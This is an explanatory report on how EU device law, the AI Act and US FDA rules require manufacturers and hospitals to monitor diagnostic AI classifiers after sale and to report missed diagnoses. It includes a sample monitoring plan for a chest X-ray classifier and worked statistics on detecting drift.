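Hospitals rarely complain about a missed diagnosis when it happens, because nobody has noticed it. A manufacturer that waits for complaints will hear about false alarms long before it hears about missed disease, and a slow fall in sensitivity may never produce a complaint. EU device law therefore requires manufacturers to look for problems before anyone reports harm. In the US, the FDA can require this for some classifiers but only recommends it for most. EU hospitals will have their own duty to monitor from August 2028, while monitoring by US hospitals is mostly voluntary.

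### Surveillance systems and plans under EU device law

Article 83 of the MDR requires a manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system for each device, in proportion to its risk. The manufacturer must actively and systematically gather data on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. It must use these data to update its risk assessment, clinical evaluation and instructions, and take corrective action where the data show it is needed.

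Under Article 84, the monitoring system must follow a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. Annex III lists what the plan must cover, including incidents, complaints, user feedback, scientific literature and public information about similar devices. It also requires "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefits and risks. This is the most important item for a classifier, but the annex names no indicators.

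A manufacturer that chooses the number of complaints as its only indicator could overlook a large fall in its classifier's sensitivity. Suppose the classifier reads a million X-rays a year, of which 20,000 show the disease, and hospitals complain about one missed case in 200. At a sensitivity of 90%, the classifier misses 2,000 cases and the manufacturer receives about 10 complaints. If sensitivity falls to 80%, missed cases rise to 4,000 and complaints to about 20. A notified body could reasonably reject complaints as the only indicator for such a product, though no rule requires it to.

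These duties already apply, including to older products still on sale under the MDR's transitional rules. Even a classifier that no notified body has assessed must therefore have a surveillance system that meets the MDR. Articles 78 and 79 of the IVDR contain almost the same requirements for software that analyses samples.

The MDR places no general duty on hospitals to monitor the devices they buy, although national law may do so.

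### Clinical follow-up and periodic safety reports

The surveillance plan must include a plan for post-market clinical follow-up or a justification for leaving it out. This follow-up means collecting clinical data from the device's normal use to confirm that it remains safe and performs as intended. Part B of Annex XIV to the MDR mentions general methods, such as user feedback and literature searches, and specific ones, such as patient registers and new studies. The manufacturer must explain its choice of methods and set a timetable. The IVDR's version, in Part B of Annex XIII, is called post-market performance follow-up.

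The most informative follow-up for a classifier compares its results with confirmed diagnoses at hospitals that use it. A satisfaction survey of radiologists is much cheaper, but radiologists cannot report misses they have not noticed. Both methods fit the wording of the annex, so the quality of the follow-up depends heavily on what the notified body accepts.

The manufacturer must also regularly summarise its findings, in a post-market surveillance report for lower-risk devices and a periodic safety update report for the others.

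| Risk class | Report | Minimum frequency | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | Surveillance report | When necessary | Authorities on request |
| MDR class IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years | Notified body; authorities on request |
| MDR class IIb | Periodic safety update report | Every year | Notified body; authorities on request |
| MDR class III | Periodic safety update report | Every year | Notified body, which must review it; authorities |
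| IVDR classes A and B | Surveillance report | When necessary | Notified body and authorities on request |
| IVDR class C | Periodic safety update report | Every year | Notified body; authorities on request |
| IVDR class D | Periodic safety update report | Every year | Notified body, which must review it; authorities |

A periodic safety update report must contain the conclusions on benefit and risk, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, the sales volume, and an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population the device is used on. The population estimate could reveal drift. If a manufacturer tested its classifier on outpatients and finds that most hospitals now use it in intensive care, it has good reason to measure accuracy there. But neither regulation gives hospitals a right to see the report, so a hospital may not learn that the manufacturer has found a decline in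 accuracy elsewhere.

The Medical Device Coordination Group has published guidance on these reports (MDCG 2022-21) and, in December 2025, on post-market surveillance as a whole (MDCG 2025-10). Its 2025 questions and answers on the AI Act (MDCG 2025-6) cover how manufacturers can combine the two sets of duties. None of this guidance is binding.

### What Article 72 of the AI Act adds

Article 72 of the AI Act requires manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to have their own monitoring system. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 72*, they must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, such as a program that a hospital might install to sharpen X-rays before the classifier receives them.

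Article 72 is more demanding than the MDR in one respect, because it links monitoring to continuing compliance. A manufacturer that only counts complaints cannot tell whether the accuracy declared in its instructions still holds, so there is a good argument that Article 72 requires some measurement of accuracy in use. It does not set a method or frequency, and requires only that the monitoring system be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

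The original AI Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, and list what the plan must contain, by 2 February 2026 (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Recital 41 describes the template as voluntary, but the plan itself remains compulsory and must be part of the technical documentation. Legislators wanted to let manufacturers adapt monitoring to their own organisations, which makes sense given how much the best method varies with the disease. However, notified bodies will have less basis for challenging a plan that lacks detail.

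Article 72(4) lets a device manufacturer add the missing elements to its existing MDR or IVDR plan instead of running two separate systems, provided that the result gives an equivalent level of protection.

In practice, the Article 72 duty starts for medical devices on 2 August 2028. The July regulation postponed only the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets their requirements. Article 72 is in another chapter and has no delayed date of its own, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and a medical device can't be one before that date.

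Products already on sale by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. This deadline could cover software sold to public hospitals, although the provision does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption has no end date for software sold to private hospitals. This is odd because a classifier left without updates for years is likely to drift. The manufacturer would still have its MDR duties.

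### Logs and the hospital's duty to monitor

Monitoring a classifier requires a record of what it does. From August 2028, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to support monitoring. Manufacturers (Article 19) and hospitals (Article 26(6)) will have to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

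Six months of logs is enough to investigate a sudden jump in the flag rate, but breast screening would need several years of them, because some missed cancers appear two or three years later. Article 12 does not list what a diagnostic system's logs must contain. A record that the software ran at 10:14 would be of little use on its own. If the log also included the score, threshold, software version and scanner model, the hospital could check most of the signals that need no diagnosis.

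Article 26(5) will require hospitals to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the manufacturer. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities.

How much monitoring a hospital has to do depends largely on the manufacturer's instructions. If they call for a weekly check of the flag rate and a report of any change of more than a third, the hospital has a clear task. If they call only for the hospital to "monitor performance regularly", it could argue that an occasional discussion among radiologists is enough. A manufacturer could also use the instructions to shift expensive work to its customers. Hospitals should therefore read the monitoring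 instructions before they buy the software.

### When the FDA can require monitoring

US law has no general requirement to measure a classifier's accuracy after sale. The FDA has several binding tools, which differ in the devices they cover and in what the FDA can require under them.

| Tool | Diagnostic classifiers covered | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system rules | Nearly all | Procedures for feedback, complaints and corrective action |
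| Conditions of approval | Class III only | Continuing evaluation and periodic reports, including new studies |
| Special controls | Class II types whose controls include monitoring | Whatever the controls for that type specify |
| Section 522 order | Class II and III devices that meet certain criteria | A surveillance study with a plan the FDA has approved |

The quality system rules in 21 CFR Part 820 have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. A manufacturer must gather information from production and from use after sale, feed it into risk management, investigate complaints and correct the causes of problems. The rules do not require a study of the classifier's sensitivity.

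Under 21 CFR 814.82, the FDA can attach conditions to the premarket approval of class III devices, but few diagnostic classifiers are in class III.

Special controls are the most practical way to require monitoring of class II devices after sale. The statute lets the FDA set controls such as postmarket surveillance and patient registries for a device type, and every later product of that type must then comply. The FDA can also require follow-up as part of a De Novo decision. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a device that uses AI to help primary care doctors assess suspicious skin lesions. Because the original studies included few melanomas in some groups, the FDA required the company to test the device after sale on patients more representative of the US population.

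Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order surveillance of an individual class II or III device, including one it has already cleared. The device must meet at least one of these criteria:

- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences;
- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- it stays in the body for more than a year, or it supports or sustains life outside a health facility.

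Only the first two are likely to apply to a classifier. Software that alerts specialists to strokes could meet the first, because a missed alert can delay treatment and leave a patient permanently disabled. This would be harder to argue for a retinal screening test, because the disease progresses slowly. After an order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and must start surveillance within 15 months. The FDA can require up to 36 months of prospective surveillance, and a longer period normally needs the manufacturer's agreement. A 36-month study would not cover a scanner change in the fifth year.

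The FDA can compel a manufacturer to monitor the accuracy of a 510(k) classifier if the special controls for its type require it, or if the device meets the criteria for a section 522 order. Under section 522, the FDA can make surveillance a condition of clearance only for devices expected to have significant use in children. If neither special controls nor a section 522 order requires monitoring, the manufacturer must handle complaints and feedback but need not measure accuracy.

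The January 2025 draft guidance also advises manufacturers to describe a performance monitoring plan in the marketing submission, particularly if they rely on monitoring to control a risk. The plan should explain how they will collect and analyse data to find changes in performance and their causes, how they will deliver fixes, and how they will tell users about the results. These contents are sensible, but the plan is optional, and even a good one is hard to enforce unless one of the binding tools also applies.

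### A sample plan for a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and radiologists still read every image. It is class IIb in the EU and class II in the US, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Forty hospitals each use it on 1,000 X-rays a week, 20 of which show a collapsed lung. The limits below are illustrative.

| Measure | Source and frequency | Alarm limit | Who acts, and how | Status |
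|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and incidents | Reports from users, as they arrive | Any report of a missed collapsed lung | Manufacturer's safety team investigates and looks for similar cases | Required in the EU and US |
| Published evidence on this and similar products | Journals and recall notices, every quarter | Good evidence of sensitivity below 85% | Manufacturer's clinical lead reassesses benefit and risk | Review required in the EU; frequency and limit are the manufacturer's choice |
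| X-rays without a result | Logs, daily | More than 5% | Hospital's imaging IT team checks the connection | Good practice |
| Flags per 1,000 X-rays | Logs, weekly | Below 43 or above 91 | Hospital's lead radiologist for AI checks patients, scanners and software versions | Good practice |
| Disagreement with radiologists' reports | Software results and final reports, weekly | Three standard deviations from the usual rate, or eight weeks in a row on one side of it | Lead radiologist reviews the disputed X-rays | Good practice |
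| Sensitivity on confirmed cases | Random sample of 3,450 X-rays from all 40 hospitals, every quarter | 12 or more misses in 69 cases | Manufacturer's clinical lead warns hospitals and decides on a fix or withdrawal | Good practice; the EU requires follow-up or a justification, but not this study |
| Sensitivity by sex and scanner maker | The same samples, combined every year | 10 percentage points below another group | Manufacturer's clinical lead investigates and updates the instructions | Good practice |
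| Results after a change | 20 confirmed cases: stored X-rays after a software update, new ones after a scanner change | Fewer than 15 detected | Lead radiologist suspends the software | Good practice |

EU law also requires the written plan, with indicators and thresholds, and a yearly safety update report for this risk class. Under Article 15 of the MDR, the manufacturer must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose tasks include ensuring that the manufacturer meets its surveillance duties. From August 2028, the hospital's duty under Article 26(5) will include any monitoring that the instructions assign to it. In the US, the items in the last six rows would become compulsory only through special controls or a section 522 order.

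The flag limits are based on normal weekly variation. Each week, the software should flag 18 of the 20 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 49 of the other 980, a total of 67, with a standard deviation of about 8. Limits three standard deviations from that total would cause four or five false alarms a year across all 40 hospitals, and somewhat more if the mix of patients varies from week to week. If a new scanner lowered specificity to 90%, the total would rise to about 116 and the hospital would almost certainly notice in the first week. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the total would drop only to 59, with about a 1% chance of an alarm in any given week.

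That is why the plan includes a quarterly sample with confirmed diagnoses. Each hospital contributes about 86 randomly chosen X-rays, and two radiologists read them without seeing the software's result. The sample should contain about 69 collapsed lungs, the number calculated earlier for detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A limit of 12 misses would cause a false alarm about once in six years. Over a year, the samples contain about 276 cases, enough for a rough comparison between men and women.

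The limits for disagreement follow advice that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) gave the FDA. RSNA (2025) recommended acting on a result several standard deviations from the historical average, or on several consecutive results on one side of it, rather than on every fluctuation. It also described monthly comparisons with other hospitals that use the same model, and a yearly review by experts. When performance appears to fall, RSNA advised looking first for causes outside the model, such as a new scanner whose image labels the software does not recognise, or temporary staff who use the product incorrectly.

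A hospital also has to decide in advance who may switch the software off. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, made this point at a conference in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Overriding one result, suspending the software across a department and bringing it back into use are separate decisions, and each needs someone authorized to make it. In the sample plan, the lead radiologist can suspend the software, so the hospital needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

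### Whether monitoring should be compulsory

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on monitoring methods, performance measures, data sources, the influence of users and practical barriers. The agency observed that companies test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA had received more than 100 comments by the 1 December 2025 deadline, and MedTech Dive summarised them.

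Manufacturers opposed a universal requirement. The trade association AdvaMed argued that the quality system rules already provide good surveillance mechanisms, that no single approach suits every device, and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. Olympus also favoured existing quality systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk than models that keep learning from new data, and may need no monitoring after sale.

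AdvaMed is right that one monitoring method will not suit every product, but regulators could require each manufacturer to have a method without prescribing which one. The argument for exempting locked models is weak, because drift can occur without any change to the software, as it did with Google's mammography classifier in London. Almost all diagnostic classifiers on sale are locked, so the exemption would also cover nearly the whole market.

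Some lawyers doubt that the FDA could impose a general duty. Newberger (2025), whose firm advises device companies, asked in *Request for Comments* what authority the agency would have to add requirements to devices it had already authorised, and argued that special obligations for AI devices would need a change in the statute. Section 522 already gives the FDA some of this authority, because an order can cover a device that is on the market. But the agency has to show that the device meets the criteria, and a blanket order for more than a thousand AI devices would probably fail that test. Setting special controls one device type at a time is legally safer, but would take years.

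Most of the professional and patient groups wanted more monitoring. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) said continuous monitoring for drift should be standard, with set triggers for retesting or correcting a device. It compared the system it wanted for adaptive algorithms to the way medicines are monitored for side effects. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that an AI error can lead to extra visits, extra tests and distress, which ordinary performance measures rarely capture. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who has a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI affects their care and when a model changes.

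ECRI also responded to the request, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*. ECRI ranked the use of AI in diagnosis as its top patient-safety concern for 2026, mainly because clinicians may trust a model too much. At one of its webinars, 7% of participants said they knew of cases at their facility where AI could have contributed to an incident that caused or might have caused harm. Participants were not a random sample, so the figure does not show how common these incidents are.

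The strongest case for compulsory monitoring is that voluntary monitoring puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A manufacturer that measures sensitivity every quarter will sometimes find a decline and have to tell its customers, while a competitor that never measures it has nothing to disclose and may look more reliable. A requirement that applied to every product of the same type would remove that disadvantage.

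### Who should pay

Hospitals and medical societies said that monitoring is the manufacturers' job. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argued that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell, because hospitals often cannot see how a model works, which makes its flaws hard to find. It suggested that the FDA require monitoring according to risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, with set performance measures, limits that trigger further evaluation, and a duty to inform users. It added that many rural and safety-net hospitals have not adopted AI because they lack the staff to monitor it. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do the monitoring.

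Under the sample plan, two radiologists need a combined 115 hours a quarter to read the 3,450 X-rays, if each reading takes a minute. At an assumed $200 an hour, that costs $92,000 a year, or $2,300 for each of the 40 hospitals. A single hospital would have to pay the full $92,000 to get the same precision on its own. Because pooling saves so much, it makes sense for the manufacturer or a shared registry to organise the confirmed sample, whoever pays for it.

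Hospitals would probably pay much of the monitoring cost. The American Hospital Association notes that manufacturers often pass application fees on through higher prices, and they could do the same with monitoring costs. Spreading the cost over all buyers would still be fairer to small hospitals than leaving each to build its own programme. But for a product with only three customers, the same study would cost each of them more than $30,000 a year, so a fixed requirement could drive small manufacturers out of the market. A rule could allow for this by basing the sample size on how many patients the product reaches.

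The association also proposed that manufacturers that submit detailed monitoring plans, backed by additional special controls, could clear several uses of a product in fewer 510(k) applications. This would give companies a reason to accept monitoring. But because there would be less evidence before sale, it would be safe only if the FDA checked the monitoring results and acted on them.

### Who holds the diagnoses

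A manufacturer may receive every score its software produces and still not know which patients were ill. The hospital holds or can obtain the radiologists' reports, biopsy results and later records, but privacy law limits what it may share. The AI Act doesn't fully solve this problem, because Article 72 refers to data that hospitals "may" provide and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the manufacturer only "where relevant". The manufacturer has to analyse performance without a clear right to the diagnoses, so it should secure access to them in its sales contracts.

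Radiologists' reports are the easiest source of diagnoses to compare with the software's results. The American College of Radiology (2025) told the FDA that final reports are the primary clinical reference standard, and that hospitals should continuously track how often the software agrees with them. It acknowledged that automated comparisons can be wrong and that experts need to review the disagreements.

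Radiology reports are a weaker reference standard if the radiologist saw the software's result first. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung, the software detects 90, and radiologists never dismiss a correct flag. The table shows the sensitivity the hospital would calculate if it treated the reports as correct.

| Share of the software's misses that radiologists catch | Apparent sensitivity when the true figure is 90% | Apparent sensitivity when the true figure is 80% |
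|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 80% |
| Half | 95% (90 of 95) | 89% (80 of 90) |
| One in ten | 99% (90 of 91) | 98% (80 of 82) |

If radiologists catch only one in ten of the software's misses, a fall of 10 percentage points in sensitivity looks like a fall of about one point. The software therefore appears to perform better when radiologists check it less carefully. Tracking how often they agree with the software is still useful for detecting false alarms and sudden faults, but to measure sensitivity, a hospital or manufacturer needs some readings by people who have not seen the software's result, or a later test such as a CT scan.

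Some products are harder still to check. The college noted that radiologists cannot easily verify certain measurements in daily work, and that a risk score may take years of follow-up to confirm. To check such products, a manufacturer would need patients' later records, which few hospitals have arranged to share.

### Radiology registries and hospital programmes

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry addresses part of the data problem. Software at the hospital collects the AI's results, the final radiology reports and technical details of the images. It checks that the records are complete and removes identifying information before sending a limited dataset to the college. The images stay at the hospital. The registry compares how often the AI's results agree with the final reports at each hospital with national figures for the same product or for others that do the same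 task. It also tracks results by software version and patient group.

Such a comparison can help locate a fault. If agreement falls at one hospital but stays stable at 50 others with the same version, the cause is probably local. If it falls everywhere after an update, the manufacturer should look at the update first. However, the registry has the same weakness as its reference standard. If radiologists everywhere defer to the same product, all the hospitals will report high agreement even if the product is wrong.

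The college says 2,321 facilities actively use the software platform on which Assess-AI runs, but they also use it for other programmes, so this figure is not a count of those monitoring AI. The college asked the FDA to count participation in a registry towards manufacturers' surveillance commitments. That would bring in more hospitals and make monitoring cheaper. It would also benefit the college, which operates the registry. The FDA could reasonably agree if the registry also collected a sample of blinded readings.

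The college's ARCH-AI programme also recognises imaging departments that follow the college's recommended practices for choosing, testing and monitoring AI. Bizzo (2024), in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, counted 18 recognised centres and 48 more preparing to join. In its 2025 comments, the college said it was drafting a practice standard as the basis for a future accreditation programme. It also said some hospitals introduce a product in three stages over three to six months: a test on cases with known diagnoses, limited use on current patients, and full use with continuing monitoring.

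The Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, published guidance for hospitals on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance has seven elements, one of which is continuing quality monitoring. It is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. If the Joint Commission made the monitoring element an accreditation standard, it would affect US hospitals much more than FDA guidance, which is addressed to manufacturers.

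### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On 3 December ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Schabacker had mentioned the contract in November, when he said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for measuring how devices perform over time. He did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

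Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals and recruit members until March 2027. It will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and the results will go into public interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Yesil calls this a nationwide, real-time surveillance system, but Schabacker's account was more modest, and volunteer hospitals can cover only some of the more than 1,600 AI devices the FDA has authorised. If data collection starts after recruitment closes, a full year of data will not be available until spring 2028.

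Public results would help buyers, who now rarely see performance data collected after a product's launch. Their value will depend on how ECRI establishes the true diagnoses. If it relies on radiologists' reports, the dashboards could show high agreement simply because radiologists trust the product. The results' value will also depend on which hospitals take part. Those that volunteer probably monitor their software better than most, and the rural hospitals that the American Hospital Association described have the least capacity to participate.

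The contract does not require any manufacturer to monitor its device or any other hospital to share data. But if the pilot finds that sensitivity has fallen for a type of classifier whose misses can cause serious harm, the FDA would have evidence for a section 522 order or a new special control. If it finds little drift over 12 months, manufacturers would have a better argument that their existing quality systems are enough, at least for the devices and hospitals in the study.

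## When a wrong result must be reported

EU and US device law requires manufacturers to report some harmful events to the authorities within days or weeks. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for products that either work or fail, such as infusion pumps. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% misses one case in ten even when it works as its manufacturer declared. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which missed diagnoses are ordinary errors and which are reportable events.

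### Incidents under the MDR and IVDR

Article 2 of the MDR defines an incident as a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. The term also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects, and use errors caused by the device's ergonomic design. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health (even a temporary one) or a serious public health threat. A near miss can therefore be a serious incident. If a fault stops the software from flagging a tumour, the manufacturer may have to report the fault even if a radiologist finds the tumour the same afternoon.

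A classifier's errors harm patients through the decisions that follow, so the word "indirectly" is important. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on reporting terms gives misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and absence of treatment as examples of indirect harm, according to Casus Consulting's comparison of its two versions. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance to comply with MDR/IVDR* that the group revised the guidance in November 2024, partly to clarify how erroneous results and indirect harm apply to sample-based tests. The guidance is not binding. False alarms can also cause serious harm, such as unnecessary removal of an organ, but a repeat scan would not normally qualify.

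The IVDR defines "serious" in the same way but defines "incident" more broadly. Instead of side-effects, it includes any harm from a medical decision, or from action taken or not taken, based on the device's result. A wrong result that harms a patient is therefore an incident even if the software worked as designed.

Article 82 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the IVDR, exempts many of these errors from individual reporting. It exempts "expected erroneous results" that the manufacturer has clearly documented and quantified in the product information and technical documentation, and that are subject to trend reporting. The equivalent MDR exemption, quoted in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 87*, covers only "expected side-effects". A missed tumour is not a side-effect in the ordinary sense, so software that reads tissue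 slides has an explicit exemption that software reading mammograms lacks.

### Malfunctions and serious injuries in US law

21 CFR Part 803 requires US manufacturers to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the labelling, or otherwise perform as intended. It defines a serious injury as an injury or illness that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. Under these rules, a device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor,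 including through user error.

Both US law and the IVDR therefore use the manufacturer's own claims as a benchmark. If a classifier found 90% of cases in its trial but the manufacturer claims only 80% on the label, its miss rate could double before it fell short of the claim. If a manufacturer makes modest claims, performance can fall further before it must report the decline, although it may also sell fewer copies.

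### Deadlines for manufacturers and hospitals

The deadlines below are binding now and run from the day the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the US deadlines.

| Who reports | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU manufacturer | Serious public health threat | Immediately, at most 2 days | National authority |
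| EU manufacturer | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Immediately, at most 10 days | National authority |
| EU manufacturer | Other serious incident | Immediately, at most 15 days | National authority |
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | 30 calendar days | FDA |
| US manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | 5 work days | FDA |
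| US hospital | Death | 10 work days | FDA and manufacturer |
| US hospital | Serious injury | 10 work days | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |

In the EU, a manufacturer must report an incident once a causal link to the device is reasonably possible. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report on time, but it can send an incomplete report first. US manufacturers must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (2026).

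The EU device regulations require member states to encourage and enable health professionals, users and patients to report. They do not require hospitals to report, though national law may. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. If a stroke classifier sends no alerts for a week and a US hospital knows of no harmed patient, the hospital may report the fault but does not have to. US doctors' offices are exempt from all the hospital reporting rules. This matters for autonomous retinal screening, because the primary care practices that use it are often the first to hear that a patient has lost sight.

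### Trend reporting

A manufacturer can detect some problems only by counting errors across many patients. Article 88 of the MDR requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk, and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks.

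Article 83 of the IVDR has a similar rule for non-serious incidents, but adds "any significant increase in expected erroneous results" compared with the device's stated performance. It refers to the section of Annex I on analytical and clinical performance, including diagnostic sensitivity and specificity. Read literally, the article requires the manufacturer to report such an increase without first showing that the risks have become unacceptable, which suits classifiers well because a higher error rate is enough to trigger a report.

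Neither article sets a deadline in days or a statistical test. The manufacturer chooses the method and the observation period and must state them in its surveillance plan. If the notified body does not object to the plan, a manufacturer could compare error rates once a year and still comply, even though it might learn of a decline many months late.

### One missed cancer from a device with 90% sensitivity

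Suppose a classifier with a declared sensitivity of 90% misses a breast cancer, and doctors find it a year later at a more advanced stage.

If the software reads tissue slides, the IVDR exemption probably applies, because the manufacturer declared that the software would miss about 10% of cancers and this case may be one of them. The manufacturer would then not have to report the case individually, even though the patient was seriously harmed, but would have to count it in its trend analysis.

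Under the MDR, it is unclear whether a manufacturer must report a cancer missed by software that reads mammograms. The manufacturer can argue that the device performed as declared, so there was no malfunction or deterioration and therefore no incident. An authority could reply that the software was intended to find cancer and failed to do so. Manufacturers must report when in doubt, which favours reporting, but a manufacturer that is confident in its own interpretation of the rules will not consider the case doubtful.

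If a device is labelled as 90% sensitive, one missed case does not show that it falls short of that figure, so the miss is hard to call a malfunction under US rules. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who does not have it. That one result cannot show whether the device malfunctioned, because an 80% chance of disease implies a 20% chance of its absence. But a US manufacturer must also report serious injuries that involve no malfunction if the device may have contributed to them. On a plain reading, this includes a missed cancer that became life-threatening while diagnosis was delayed. Part 803 has no general exception for errors within the declared rate.

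If manufacturers applied that reading consistently, they would have to file many reports. The classifier described earlier, which reads a million chest X-rays a year with a sensitivity of 90%, misses 2,000 cases. Even if only one in ten of these misses seriously harmed a patient, the manufacturer would file 200 reports a year about a product that was working as declared.

### A doubling of misses after a scanner upgrade

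Suppose a hospital upgrades its scanner and the classifier's sensitivity falls from the labelled 90% to 80%. Under the MDR, this is a deterioration in performance, and it is a serious incident if the extra misses might seriously harm patients. In the US, it is a malfunction because the device no longer meets its labelled sensitivity. The manufacturer must report the malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury, or within five work days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. For the five-day deadline, a manager can become aware of the problem through a trend analysis or an individual complaint.

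Under the IVDR, a similar fall in sensitivity after a slide scanner upgrade would require a trend report. It could also require individual reports, because the manufacturer documented and quantified a miss rate of 10%, not 20%, so the extra misses are arguably not "expected". If an authority passes on a report of a suspected serious incident from a hospital or patient, the manufacturer may explain under Article 82(11) that it considers the case part of an increase in expected errors. The authority can reject this explanation and demand a full report.

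The manufacturer might argue that the new scanner was not on its list of compatible equipment. In the US, it might still have to report an injury, since user error can count as contributing to the injury. In the EU, a failure to state the restriction clearly in the instructions could itself be an incident.

In practice, the change is hard to notice, because it takes about 69 confirmed cancers to have a good chance of detecting a fall of this size. Until someone has collected that many diagnoses, the manufacturer may have no information that starts the reporting deadline, and a manufacturer that never collects them may never have to report the decline.

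### A cancer that the clinician also overlooked

If the software and a radiologist both miss a cancer on a mammogram, the radiologist's mistake does not by itself remove the manufacturer's duty to report. EU law covers events to which the device contributed indirectly, and US law covers events in which it may have been a factor. Experiments on over-reliance make it plausible that the software contributed, because its "normal" label may have made the radiologist less careful.

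The link is weaker if the radiologist read the image first, recorded it as normal and only then saw the software's result. The software did not cause the first mistake, but it failed to provide the second check that the hospital bought it for. Whether that failure is an incident or a malfunction depends on the same arguments that apply to any single miss.

In practice, cases in which both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer are among the least likely to be reported. The hospital learns of the mistake only when the cancer causes symptoms or appears on a later scan. Somebody then has to retrieve the old image, check the software's output and suspect that it contributed to the mistake. A review of the radiologist's work might not cover the software.

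### How the AI Act limits double reporting

Article 73 of the AI Act will require manufacturers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, in practice from 2 August 2028 for medical devices. These include death and serious harm to health, so without an exception manufacturers would have to report many events under two laws. Article 73(10), in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, therefore limits the duty for medical devices to infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Each member state chooses an authority to receive these reports.

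An ordinary missed cancer would have to be reported only under device law. If a classifier missed far more cancers in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report under both device law and the AI Act, because the difference could be unlawful discrimination. The general deadline under Article 73 of the AI Act is 15 days after the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the incident, or two days for a widespread infringement. Deciding whether a gap in accuracy breaches anti-discrimination law could easily take longer than 15 days, although the manufacturer may submit an incomplete report first.

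From the same date, Article 26(5) will also require a hospital that identifies a serious incident to inform the manufacturer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It is unclear whether the limit in Article 73(10) also applies to hospitals. If it does not, EU hospitals will for the first time have a general duty to report serious harm from diagnostic AI.

### AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database

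The FDA collects reports in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues searched it for reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices with 510(k) clearance and found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices. Of these, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. In both death reports, the information from the family did not indicate that the device was responsible.

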